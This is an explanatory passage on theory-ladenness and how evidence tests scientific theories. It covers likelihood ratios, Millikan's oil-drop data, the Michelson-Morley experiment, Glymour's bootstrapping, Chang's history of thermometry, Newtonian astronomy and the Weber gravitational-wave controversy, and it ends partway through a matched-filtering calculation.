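Doboszewski and Elder think theory-ladenness is a problem when the assumption rules out results that conflict with it, or makes them very unlikely even if the assumption is false. They think it is also a problem when scientists have no independent way to check the part of the procedure that relies on the assumption. In the thermometer example, scientists can avoid the circularity by comparing the mercury thermometer with another kind, although finding thermometers they could trust was historically difficult.

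### Putting the test in probabilities

We can make the first of these conditions more precise with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. In symbols, for a theory *T* and evidence *E*, it is

P(*E* | *T*) / P(*E* | not-*T*).

To update their confidence, people multiply the odds they gave the theory beforehand by this ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the theory, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

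The original design of the neutral-current experiment at Fermilab would have given a likelihood ratio of 1, because it required a muon and so would have excluded every neutral-current event. Suppose a physicist is 80 per cent confident that neutral currents do not exist, which is odds of 4 to 1. With this design, the experiment is certain to record no neutral-current events whether or not neutral currents exist, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many other events it records.

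Now suppose the physicists remove the requirement for a muon, so that if neutral currents exist, the experiment has a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one neutral-current event. Ignoring false detections, the probability of finding none would be 1 if neutral currents do not exist and 0.05 if they do. The ratio of these probabilities would be 20, and the odds against neutral currents would rise to 80 to 1. This would be much better evidence that neutral currents don't exist, because the experiment would probably have found them if they did.

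Often an assumption affects a result without guaranteeing it. Imagine an experiment that favours a theory 95 per cent of the time if the theory is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. A favourable result has a ratio of 4.75, which should raise someone's confidence from 50 per cent to about 83. But suppose the experimenters take the theory for granted when they decide whether their equipment is working. Whenever the result is unfavourable they look for a fault, and three times out of four they find something to adjust and end up with a favourable result. The probability of a favourable report is now

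0.95 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.9875

if the theory is true, and

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80

if it is false. The ratio drops to about 1.23, which should raise confidence from 50 per cent to only 55. It would take eight independent reports like this to provide as much support as one report from experimenters who left their equipment alone.

The same bias makes unfavourable reports rarer but does not weaken them as evidence against the theory. The probability of such a report drops from 0.05 to 0.0125 if the theory is true, and from 0.80 to 0.20 if it is false, so the ratio is 1 to 16 with or without the bias.

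These calculations also show that a test must be more likely to give an unfavourable result if the theory is false than if it is true. It isn't enough that the result could be unfavourable. Suppose a loose wire makes a detector give an unfavourable reading one time in ten, and a favourable one otherwise, whether the theory is true or false. Both readings then have a ratio of 1.

### Millikan's oil drops

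The American physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching tiny drops of oil between two metal plates. With no voltage on the plates, a drop falls at a steady speed because air resistance balances its weight. With the right voltage, the electric force on a charged drop makes it rise. Let *w* be the drop's weight, *F* the strength of the electric field, *q* the drop's charge, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ its speeds when falling and rising. If air resistance is proportional to speed, then

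*q* = (*w*/*F*) × (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/*v*₁.

The drop sometimes picks up ions from the air, which changes its charge and therefore its rising speed. Its weight and falling speed stay the same, so in a constant field its charge is proportional to the sum of its falling and rising speeds, *v*₁ + *v*₂. Suppose it falls at 0.5 millimetres per second and, at different times, rises at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The sums are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, which are 3, 4 and 5 times 0.2. If the drop then rose at 0.2, the sum would be 0.7, which is 3.5 times 0.2.

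Millikan assumed that charge comes in whole units when he calculated the size of one unit from these numbers. Doboszewski and Elder cite Woodward's argument that this was harmless, because the experiment could well have shown that charge does not come in units or that the units have no fixed size. Suppose the first few readings for a drop fix the unit. If charge could take any value, a later reading would have about a one in five chance of falling within a tenth of a unit of a whole number, and ten readings in a row would have about a one in ten million chance. If charge does come in units and the measurements are accurate, nearly all the readings should fall that close. So the likelihood ratio could be very large even though Millikan assumed what he was testing. The argument would fail if measurement errors were as large as the unit, because readings would then fall near whole numbers about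 as often as if charge could take any value.

One of Millikan's other assumptions did turn out to be false. He calculated each drop's weight from its falling speed using Stokes's law, a formula for a fluid's resistance to a moving sphere. In *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant*, Millikan (1913) reported that the charges on any one drop were always exact multiples of some unit, but that the unit differed between drops of different sizes. He concluded that Stokes's law becomes inaccurate when a drop is not much wider than the average distance a gas molecule travels between collisions, and he corrected the formula.

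Millikan had a good reason to blame Stokes's law, although Duhem could have pointed out that Millikan was free to keep the law and say that the unit of charge depends on the size of the drop. Millikan used the law only to find the drop's weight, so an error in it would change all the charges on one drop by the same factor and leave them exact multiples of a common unit, as he found. It is much harder to see why ions from the same air should carry different charges when they land on drops of different sizes.

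Millikan's treatment of his data is harder to defend. On 16 April 1912 he wrote "Publish" beside his measurements of the second drop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then calculated the unit of charge from them, found that it disagreed with his other values, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or explained why he had left it out. *August, 1913*, an American Physical Society article, adds that he measured many more drops between February and April 1912 than he reported, although he wrote in his paper that the reported drops were not a selected group. The evidence is in his two notebooks, which Caltech has reproduced in facsimile.

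An experimenter can have legitimate reasons to discard a drop, such as a fault in the equipment, but discarding one because it gives the wrong unit biases the results in the same way as adjusting the equipment after every unfavourable result. The remaining drops will agree with each other better than the full set did, so readers who don't know about the selection will think the unit is known more precisely than it is. The selection does less damage to the evidence that charge comes in units at all, because that evidence comes from comparing charges on the same drop. Millikan's published value, 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, was about 0.6 per cent below the modern one, probably because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air.

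### The Michelson-Morley experiment

Albert Michelson and Edward Morley used the ether theory to design an experiment whose result counted against it. In 1887 they split a beam of light, sent the two halves back and forth along paths at right angles, and recombined them to produce fringes. If light moves at a fixed speed through the ether and the earth moves through it too, a round trip along the direction of the earth's motion should take slightly longer than one across it. Turning the apparatus by 90 degrees would swap the two paths and shift the fringes by

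2*Lv*²/*λc*²

times the distance between them, where *L* is the length of each path, *v* is the earth's speed, *λ* is the wavelength and *c* is the speed of light. With paths of 11 metres, the earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres per second and yellow-green light, this is about 0.4. Michelson and Morley found less than a twentieth of that.

They had assumed that the ether exists when they calculated what they should see, but this assumption could not make the fringes move, so their reasoning was not circular. They had also assumed that the apparatus stays the same length when it turns. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently suggested that objects moving through the ether contract slightly along the direction of motion. An 11-metre path would have to shorten by only about 55 billionths of a metre to cancel the expected shift. Nobody could check this by laying a ruler along the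 path, because the ruler would contract too, much like the second column of mercury in the thermometer example.

How strongly the result counts against the ether therefore depends on the version of the ether theory. A near-zero shift would be extremely unlikely if there were an ether and the apparatus kept its length. But we should expect a near-zero shift if there were an ether and the apparatus contracted by the right amount, and also if Einstein's theory were true, so the likelihood ratio between those two theories is 1.

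Physicists could still test the contraction in other ways. In 1932 Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike reported an experiment with two paths of different lengths. If contraction were the only effect of moving through the ether, the fringes should have shifted as the earth's speed changed over the day and the year, but Kennedy and Thorndike found no shift. Their experiment ruled out an ether with contraction alone, but not Lorentz's theory, which by then also implied that moving clocks run slow and so explained the result.

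### Glymour's bootstrapping

In these experiments, physicists used some of their assumptions to test others. The philosopher Clark Glymour developed a general account of this kind of reasoning, which he called bootstrapping, in his 1980 book *Theory and Evidence*. In bootstrapping, scientists use one part of a theory to calculate quantities they can't measure directly, then use those quantities to test another part.

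Earman and Salmon illustrate it with the gas law *PV* = *KT*, where *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *T* its temperature above absolute zero and *K* a constant for the sample. If a litre of gas has a pressure of 100 kilopascals at 300 kelvin, *K* is 100 × 1/300, or one third. This doesn't test the law, because any measurement would have given some value for *K*. If the gas is then compressed to half a litre and warmed to 360 kelvin, the law predicts a pressure of 240 kilopascals. If the gauge shows 200 instead, *K* is about 0.28, which counts against the law.

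The first calculation used the gas law to find *K*, so the test seems to rely on the law being tested. Glymour originally allowed this, and philosophers later called it macho bootstrapping. As Earman and Salmon note, testing the gas law doesn't require it. The law implies that *PV*/*T* is the same on both occasions, and the experimenter can check this without mentioning *K*.

Their other example involves several hypotheses. A chemist has four containers of gas with the same volume, pressure and temperature. By Avogadro's law they hold equal numbers of molecules, so the weights of the gases are proportional to the weights of their molecules. The chemist believes the gases are nitrogen, carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and carbon monoxide, and finds that they weigh 28, 44, 44 and 28 grams. Carbon dioxide has one more oxygen atom than carbon monoxide, so the extra oxygen must account for 44 − 28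 = 16 grams. Nitrous oxide is a nitrogen molecule plus an oxygen atom, so its nitrogen must account for 44 − 16 = 28 grams, which matches the weight of the gas in the first container. If that gas had weighed 32 grams, the chemist's hypothesis about it would have failed, given the other three.

But the test can miss errors that cancel out. If impurities had made the nitrogen and the carbon monoxide each weigh 2 grams more, the chemist would have calculated 14 grams for oxygen and 30 for nitrogen, and the first container would still have matched. Glymour therefore wanted scientists to test each hypothesis in several ways, using different auxiliary assumptions.

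Glymour's main historical example was Kepler's laws. The first is that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and the second is that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. In *Theory Comparison and Relevant Evidence*, van Fraassen quotes Glymour's remark that seventeenth-century astronomers could confirm each of these laws only by using the other. This need not be circular, because three well-chosen observations of a planet are enough to determine its orbit, and a fourth can then conflict with that orbit.

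Douven and Meijs (2006), in *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative*, defend bootstrapping against the charge of circularity in the same way. They argue that if it were really circular, no theory could fail a bootstrap test. Glymour required that some possible evidence would count against each hypothesis, even under the same auxiliary assumptions.

### Christensen's objection

Christensen (1983), in *Glymour on Evidential Relevance*, showed that this requirement was too easy to satisfy. Suppose a theory claims that all ravens are black and that everything is divine. Together, these claims imply that a thing is divine if and only if it is black or not a raven. Someone who uses this as an auxiliary assumption and finds a black raven can infer that the raven is divine. A white raven would have led to the opposite result, so the test could have failed. By Glymour's rules, a black raven therefore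 supports the claim that everything is divine.

The same trick works with Kepler's third law, which says that the square of a planet's period divided by the cube of its average distance from the sun is the same for all planets. Glymour had said that astronomers must observe at least two planets to test it. Christensen used an auxiliary assumption with two parts. If one planet obeys Kepler's first two laws, a second planet has the same ratio as the first; if it doesn't, the second planet has twice the ratio. Kepler's theory implies both parts. It implies the second only because it says that every planet obeys the first two laws, and logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. An astronomer could then "test" the third law by observing only the first planet.

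In *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing*, Glymour (1983) accepted that his formal definition had failed but thought one extra rule would fix it. Roughly, the hypothesis under test must not imply that an auxiliary assumption is equivalent to a statement that uses only some of the assumption's terms. If everything is divine, the assumption about ravens is equivalent to "all ravens are black", which doesn't mention divinity, so the rule excludes that assumption. Douven and Meijs report that Glymour later also banned macho bootstrapping, after criticism from Christensen, van Fraassen and Aron Edidin.

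In *The Irrelevance of Bootstrapping*, Christensen (1990) argued that the new rule excluded good tests and still allowed bad ones. Suppose researchers believe that everyone with AIDS has a certain virus, and that people with AIDS have a certain antibody if and only if they have the virus. Finding the antibody in patients is evidence for the first belief, but under the new rule it is irrelevant. Now suppose someone believes that all and only Zoroastrians will have eternal life, that anyone who wears a sudra, a Zoroastrian religious garment, is a Zoroastrian, and that all and only Zoroastrians pray to Ahura Mazda. Under the new rule, seeing a neighbour pray in a sudra supports the belief about eternal life. Someone who believes instead that Zoroastrians are the only people who will not have eternal life could claim the same support.

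Likelihood ratios give the right answer in both cases. A neighbour is just as likely to pray in a sudra whichever belief about the afterlife is true, so the ratio is 1. For the virus, suppose one hypothesis is that all AIDS patients have it and the other is that half of them do. If the antibody reliably indicates the virus, a patient is twice as likely to have the antibody on the first hypothesis as on the second. If all ten patients in a random sample had the antibody, the ratio would be 1,024.

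Douven and Meijs developed a probabilistic version of bootstrapping, in which evidence supports a hypothesis relative to auxiliary assumptions if it makes the hypothesis more probable than those assumptions alone do. They also point out that auxiliary assumptions can protect a hypothesis to different degrees. For example, if the assumptions alone make a hypothesis 50 per cent probable, evidence that is four times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false raises this to 80 per cent. If the assumptions already make it 95 per cent probable, the same evidence raises it only to about 99 per cent, so passing the test adds little.

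The disadvantage of using probabilities is that scientists have to judge how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false, and they can't settle this with a rule about the form of their statements. Christensen's examples suggest that they can't avoid such judgements. The only reason to believe that a raven's colour indicates whether it is divine is that one already believes everything is divine. But researchers can test whether the antibody indicates infection by looking for the virus itself in blood samples from people with and without the antibody, without assuming that everyone with AIDS is infected.

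## How can theory and measurement correct each other over time?

In the eighteenth century, scientists couldn't verify a mercury thermometer by checking it against another kind, because they had no other kind that they knew to be accurate. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang called this the problem of nomic measurement, "nomic" meaning that it involves a law. Scientists need a law to convert the height of the mercury into a temperature, as NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book, explains. To test that law, they would have to compare heights with temperatures, but they can't find the temperatures without a thermometer.

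Scientists solved this problem gradually, by starting with standards they couldn't fully justify and using the results to improve those standards. Astronomers did something similar with Newton's theory of gravity.

### Making a fixed point

Thermometer makers needed events that always happen at the same temperature, so that they could mark the same points on every instrument. The boiling of water was one candidate, but when the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in where they marked the boiling point. Air pressure explained some of this variation, but removing dissolved air from water could also raise the temperature at which it boiled. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, shook a flask of water for four weeks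 to remove the air. The water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively.

De Luc could discover this with a thermometer calibrated using boiling water because he only needed it to give the same reading under the same conditions. If the mercury stands higher in airless water than in ordinary boiling water, the two are not equally hot, whatever numbers are on the scale.

This kind of overheating is easy to avoid. According to the NYU slides, ordinary water boils normally if it still contains air and the vessel is slightly dirty or rough. Henry Cavendish advised holding the thermometer in the steam rather than the water, because the steam stays close to the usual boiling point.

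### Mercury, alcohol or air?

Suppose a thermometer maker marks the liquid's level at 0 and 100 degrees and divides the distance between the marks into a hundred equal parts. This assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. Thermometers made this way with mercury, alcohol and water agree at both marks. But when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26, so at most one of them can be right.

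De Luc tried to find out which thermometer liquid was most accurate by mixing equal amounts of water at the melting point of ice and at the boiling point. He reasoned that the mixture's temperature should be exactly halfway between the two, at 40 degrees on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he decided that mercury was the best liquid for thermometers.

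De Luc assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree. John Dalton and René-Just Haüy both used the caloric theory to reject this assumption, but Dalton thought the mixture must be hotter than De Luc had calculated and Haüy thought it must be cooler. Modern measurements put the mixture within about a tenth of a degree of halfway, so De Luc's assumption was very nearly true, though he could not have shown this without a thermometer he already trusted.

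Gases looked promising because, as Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac reported in 1802, they all expand by the same fraction when heated by the same amount. But they might all expand unevenly in the same way. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to show by calculation that they expand evenly. He argued that the pressure of a gas is proportional to *ρ*²*c*², where *ρ* is its density and *c* is the amount of free caloric in each molecule, and that its temperature is proportional to *ρc*². Dividing one by the other shows that pressure is proportional to density times temperature, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas increases evenly with temperature. Laplace's derivation relied on caloric, a fluid that does not exist, but its result is the modern law for an ideal gas.

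### Regnault's test

Regnault published results in 1847 that did not depend on any theory of heat. He asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. If they don't, they can't all be right, because a body can have only one temperature at a time.

Mercury thermometers failed this test. When Regnault's air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers agreed with each other much more closely. Regnault kept the air at a nearly constant volume and measured its pressure. He filled two thermometers with air at different densities, so that at 0 degrees the pressure was 763 millimetres of mercury in one and 583 in the other. At the highest temperature he compared, they read 339.68 and 339.39. A thermometer filled with a different gas, listed as sulfuric acid, read almost 3 degrees lower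 than the air thermometer at around 320, so the rule that all gases expand alike is only approximate.

Regnault's air thermometer contained a mercury thermometer, which he used to measure the temperature of the air in thin connecting tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate because the tubes held very little air and did not get hot enough for mercury thermometers to give very different readings. If the tubes held a hundredth of the air, for example, an error of one degree there would change the final reading by only about a hundredth of a degree.

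But Regnault had not shown that air expands evenly. If someone squared every reading on an air thermometer and divided by 100, the points 0 and 100 would stay where they are, but 50 would become 25. Any two thermometers that agreed exactly on the old scale would agree exactly on the new one, so Regnault's test can't show which scale is right. He was also lucky to get a clear result. Several types of thermometer might each have passed while disagreeing with one another, or none might have passed.

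### Kelvin's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted to define temperature without relying on any particular substance. He used Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which implies that the most efficient possible engine working between two temperatures is equally efficient whatever substance it contains. In the version of the scale that physicists adopted, the ratio of the two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat the engine takes in to the heat it gives out:

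*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂.

If the engine takes in 373 joules from boiling water and gives out 273 joules to melting ice, the two temperatures are in the ratio 373 to 273.

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson had to connect the definition to a real thermometer. He and James Joule did this by forcing gases through a porous plug. A gas that obeyed the ideal gas law exactly would come out as warm as it went in. Air comes out about a quarter of a degree cooler for each atmosphere of pressure it loses. Physicists can use such measurements to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, Joule and Thomson established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with that scale for practical purposes.

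They had to measure the cooling with ordinary thermometers, which looks circular. But a roughly correct scale can be good enough to measure its own small errors, because if the degrees on those thermometers were wrong by 1 per cent, a cooling of 0.25 degrees would be wrong by only 0.0025 degrees.

### Progress without a prior standard

Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration. Scientists adopt a standard without being certain of it, use it in their research, and then use what they learn to refine or correct the standard. The process resembles a method for finding the square root of 2, in which you start with a guess such as 1.5, divide 2 by the guess, and average the result with the guess. This gives 1.4167, and repeating the step gives 1.41422. But you can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, whereas nobody could check a thermometer against the true temperature.

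Scientists can still recognize when a new standard improves on an old one. It may give more consistent results, distinguish smaller differences or work over a wider range, and it may explain where the old one went wrong. People first trusted thermometers because the readings usually went up when things felt hotter. But if you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in the same bowl of lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermometer gives a single reading. So people had good reason to trust the thermometer over their sense of touch, even though touch had led them to trust thermometers. As Granados Mateo puts it, a standard is justified retrospectively, by the corrections it makes possible.

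The same thing happened when scientists extended the scale to low temperatures. Cavendish measured the freezing point of mercury by assuming that mercury contracts regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later measured it with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which produces a voltage that depends on temperature. All the instruments gave about −40 °C. Each was open to doubt, but they relied on different physical effects, so they were unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount.

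### Newton's theory as a research tool

When a planet or moon was not where Newton's theory predicted, astronomers usually assumed that the theory was true and asked what else was affecting the motion. Some planet or moon was nearly always in the wrong place. Between 1687 and the 1990s, there were only about thirty years, starting in 1788, when astronomers knew of no significant discrepancy. George Smith argues in *Closing the Loop* that astronomers therefore can't have tested the theory, as people often assume, by predicting where the planets would be and checking whether they were there.

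Newton realized that the planets pull on one another in such complicated ways that none of them follows exactly the same orbit twice. An astronomer can only calculate how a planet would move if the bodies and forces in the calculation were the only ones affecting it. If the planet's actual motion differs from this in a regular way, the astronomer looks for a physical cause, checks that the cause has other effects too, adds it to the calculation and compares again. The new calculation often reveals a smaller discrepancy that the larger one had hidden. Smith calls this process "closing the loop".

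The discovery of Neptune is the most famous success. By the mid-1840s Uranus was 120 arcseconds from its predicted position, about a fifteenth of the width of the full moon. Jupiter and Saturn shift Uranus by more than this, so astronomers had to allow for them before the pattern became clear. Urbain Leverrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune near there in 1846. Both men had made the planet much too massive and its orbit much too elongated, but these errors did not matter much because observers could see its disc through a telescope. Astronomers also found that Neptune had small, previously unnoticed effects on Saturn.

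Usually, though, the cause was some known detail whose effects astronomers had overlooked, not a new planet. In 1785 Laplace explained a fluctuation in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn that takes almost 900 years and shifts Saturn's position in the sky by up to twice the apparent width of the moon. The fluctuation depends on the shapes and relative positions of the two orbits.

Sometimes the measurements were at fault. In 1919 Ernest Brown completed a theory of the moon's motion with more than 1,400 terms derived from gravity, plus one that he added only to match the observations. Without that term, the moon's calculated and observed positions differed by up to 15 arcseconds. Either an unknown force was acting on the moon or something was wrong with the clock, which at the time was the earth's rotation.

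These explanations had different consequences for Mercury and the sun. The moon takes about 27 seconds to move 15 arcseconds. If the clock was wrong by 27 seconds, Mercury should be out of place by between 4 and 5 arcseconds and the sun by about 1, because they move more slowly than the moon. A force acting only on the moon would not displace them. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones showed that the discrepancies of Mercury, Venus and the sun matched the moon's once he allowed for their different speeds. So the earth's rotation was irregular, and in 1950 astronomers adopted a new time scale that corrected for it. Atomic clocks have since confirmed the irregularity. Astronomers had used the earth's rotation as a clock to time the observations that tested Newton's theory, and then used the theory to correct that clock.

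### Why Mercury was different

The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun, its perihelion, moves slowly around the sun. In 1895 Simon Newcomb calculated that it moved 575.1 arcseconds per century relative to the stars, and that the pull of the other planets accounted for 531.7 of these. That left about 43 arcseconds unexplained, with an uncertainty of about 2. Leverrier had first reported the discrepancy in 1859, putting it at about 38.

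Astronomers considered physical causes other than an unknown planet, which they called Vulcan. One was that the sun's mass was unevenly distributed, but this would have distorted its visible shape more than measurements allowed. Newcomb rejected many other proposals because they conflicted with the orbits of Venus, Earth or Mars.

In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested slightly changing Newton's law of gravity, in which the force decreases with the square of the distance. If the exponent were 2 + *δ*, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit would advance by about 180*δ* degrees each orbit. With *δ* = 0.00000016, this is about a tenth of an arcsecond, which adds up to about 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits Mercury makes in a century. But the moon orbits the earth about 1,337 times a century, so the same change would advance its closest point by an extra 140 arcseconds in that time. By 1903 Brown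 had shown that the moon's motion allowed at most a quarter of the change that Hall needed.

Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, gave the missing 43 arcseconds without any adjustment. It also did better than Hall's law on the other planets. Newcomb had chosen Hall's correction to fit Mercury and used it in his tables as a stopgap. It added about 17 arcseconds per century for Venus and 10 for the earth, whereas Einstein's theory gives 8.6 and 3.8. Later observations agree with Einstein's values to within their margins of error.

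Nobody can observe the 43 arcseconds directly, since they are what remains after subtracting a calculation based on Newton's theory. Smith explains that they can still be evidence for Einstein's theory, which contradicts Newton's, because Einstein required his theory to give almost the same results as Newton's where gravity is weak and steady. The effect of the other planets is therefore still about 532 arcseconds, and the subtraction is still valid. Smith compares this with Regnault, who used a thermometer that relied on the ideal gas law to measure how gases depart from that law. Such an assumption is legitimate as long as its error is too small to affect the result.

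Astronomers could not tell at the start that an undiscovered planet would explain the discrepancy in Uranus's orbit, while the one in Mercury's orbit would require a new theory of gravity. Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that no single disagreement "stands up and waves a flag" to show that it is important. Newcomb also reported a discrepancy in the orbit of Venus, three times its probable error, which even Einstein's theory could not explain. It disappeared when the orbit was recalculated in the 1950s. Mercury's discrepancy became a serious problem for Newton's theory only because it persisted while one explanation after another failed.

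### Could everyone have agreed on a mistake?

If scientists correct their standards against one another, they might end up with standards that agree but are all wrong. Agreement has strongly influenced which measurements scientists accept. For example, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics rejected his figures because other methods gave different ones. Chang, as quoted in the NYU slides, thinks the other methods were "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own" and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

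This was still some evidence, because the methods relied on different effects, such as how long an object took to cool and how much air expanded. Agreement between two air thermometers is much weaker evidence that the scale is right, because the same mistake about how air expands would affect both. Later work protected physicists from this kind of mistake by connecting air thermometers with heat engines and with the porous-plug experiments, where an uneven scale would have caused problems.

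However, the choice of temperature scale was partly conventional. Thomson's first absolute scale, from 1848, was as independent of particular substances as his later one, but the two are related by a logarithm, so equal steps on one are not equal steps on the other. No experiment could show that either scale was false. Physicists had good reasons to prefer the later one, including that it makes the gas law simple, but it would be misleading to say they discovered the true size of a degree.

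Astronomers could have protected any theory by inventing a hidden body for each discrepancy, but they required a proposed cause to have other effects too. Newton's calculation accounted for only half of the movement of the moon's apogee, the point where it is furthest from the earth. He seems to have suspected that the earth's magnetism caused the rest, but he did not treat the missing half as a measurement of the magnetic force. Alexis Clairaut at first proposed adding a term to the law of gravity, then found in 1749 that a more thorough calculation with Newton's law accounted for the whole movement.

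It also helped that astronomers could record a planet's position without using Newton's law of gravity. They needed theories of light and a way to tell the time, but these could not make the position agree with the law. Because each calculation included the causes astronomers had already found, a serious mistake about one of them would probably have spoiled later results. Spencer Jones would not have found matching patterns in the moon and Mercury if many of the hundreds of effects he subtracted had been wrong.

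For two centuries, these safeguards did not reveal that Newton's theory was only approximate. Smith calls the evidence parochial because it all came from a solar system where gravity is weak and almost steady.

The orbits also left one part of Newton's law untested, the claim that a body's pull is proportional to its mass. Astronomers inferred the masses of the planets from how strongly they pulled on other things, then used those masses to calculate the same pull. If the claim had been false, they would have calculated the wrong masses but still predicted the right orbits. The reasoning here really was circular, so the successful predictions did not support the claim. Physicists had to test it in the laboratory with objects whose masses they could vary, which they began to do only in the second half of the nineteenth century.

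Still, most of what astronomers learned by using Newton's theory survived its replacement. Under the new theory, Neptune still disturbs Uranus by the same amount, within the accuracy of the observations. Smith argues that anyone who denied this would have to dismiss a long series of successful explanations as coincidence. He doesn't think evidence could ever completely rule out coincidence, and he is reluctant to apply his account to other sciences, because the solar system is unusual in being dominated by a single, fairly simple force.

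Astronomers now face a similar problem with galaxies, whose outer parts move faster than the gravity of their visible matter can explain. Most think the cause is unseen "dark" matter, as Leverrier and Adams thought an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus, but some physicists would rather change the law of gravity. The evidence for dark matter so far comes from its gravitational effects, so astronomers have not been able to confirm it with a telescope, as they did Neptune.

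## What can scientists do when no independent check is available?

Thermometer makers could at least compare instruments that worked in different ways. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, had no such check in the 1960s, because he was trying to detect gravitational waves, which nobody had ever detected. Einstein's general theory of relativity implies that accelerating masses give off these waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Weber built detectors from aluminium cylinders weighing about a ton and a half, and looked for moments when one in Maryland and another near Chicago responded together.

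From 1969, Joseph Weber reported frequent detections of gravity waves. According to *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010), the rate was about a thousand times what physicists expected from Einstein's theory. Six other experiments found no gravity waves.

### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins, who has followed this research since 1972, argued that the six failures could not settle the question on their own. Building a sensitive detector takes skills that people can't fully write down, so a group that finds nothing may have built a bad one. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, says that the only reliable way to tell whether someone has done such an experiment properly is to look at the result. But the correct result depends on whether strong gravitational waves often reach the earth. Physicists did not know whether they did, so they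 could not use the results to tell good detectors from bad ones. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress.

The regress doesn't arise in every experiment. Collins also studied a physicist who struggled to build copies of a powerful laser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes his remark that everyone agreed the test of success was whether the laser could do something like vaporize concrete.

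In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Franklin argues that physicists had good reasons to believe Weber's critics. The critics exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed each other's results. They tried Weber's preferred method of analysis on their own data and still found nothing. They also calibrated their detectors by sending pulses of known energy into the cylinders. Their own method picked up these pulses, but Weber's did not.

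Collins replied that calibration need not end the regress, because Weber could have denied that an artificial pulse affects a cylinder the way a gravitational wave does. Weber did suggest something similar, that a wave might release energy already stored in the metal. Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this by sending pulses too weak to detect into their own cylinder for two months, and none became detectable. But those pulses were artificial too, so a determined defender of Weber could have repeated the objection. Franklin concedes that the case is unusual, since in most experiments the calibration signal is clearly a good substitute for the real one.

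The best evidence against Weber did not depend on what gravitational waves are like. Richard Garwin of IBM described it in *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, a December 1974 letter to Physics Today. A programming error had created nearly all the coincidences on one four-day tape. Weber had also found an excess of coincidences between his detector and one in Rochester. But one group had recorded its times in Eastern Daylight Time and the other in Greenwich Mean Time, so the signals that seemed to coincide were four hours apart.

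Garwin's colleague James Levine showed that choosing thresholds to fit the data can produce a strong signal from pure noise. He generated two streams of random numbers, divided them into 40 segments, and for each segment chose the thresholds that gave the most coincidences. With only nine combinations to choose from, he got an excess of six standard deviations. A small bias in each segment is enough to produce an excess this large. If choosing the best combination adds one standard deviation to each segment, the total excess is 40 times as large as in one segment, but the random scatter is only √40, or 6.3, times as large. The total excess is therefore 6.3 standard deviations.

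Weber answered that he had corrected the programming error and still found about eight events a day on that tape. He also argued that Garwin's detector was too small to be a fair test. In 1976 he published data in which an excess appeared over a wide range of thresholds. Levine's random numbers show that a positive result meant little unless Weber could rule out having chosen his thresholds in this way, though they don't prove that he did.

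So the regress is easier to escape when showing that a method is bad than when showing that it is good. Physicists can discover that a method is bad without knowing whether gravitational waves exist, for example by finding that it reports them in random numbers or in recordings made four hours apart. Collins thinks Garwin's blunt public criticism also mattered, because it encouraged other physicists to treat their own negative results as decisive. This is compatible with Franklin's account, and in a joint 2016 paper Franklin and Collins agreed that their remaining differences were about historical method and people's intentions rather than deep principle.

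### Finding a signal with and without Einstein's theory

On 14 September 2015, LIGO's two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, recorded a signal that physicists named GW150914. Each detector sends laser light along two perpendicular arms four kilometres long and measures the difference in their lengths. A passing gravitational wave changes this difference by about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, much less than the width of a proton. The data consist mostly of noise.

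Matched filtering is one way to find a signal in this noise. Physicists use Einstein's theory to calculate the wave that a particular pair of merging black holes would produce, and call this wave a template. A computer slides the template along the data. At each position it multiplies the two point by point and adds up the results. Noise is as likely to push the total up as down, but a signal with the same shape as the template pushes it up when the two line up.

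Suppose a signal is spread over 1,600 independent readings and is typically a quarter as large as the noise in each one. With a perfect template, the total will be about

¼ × √1,600 = 10

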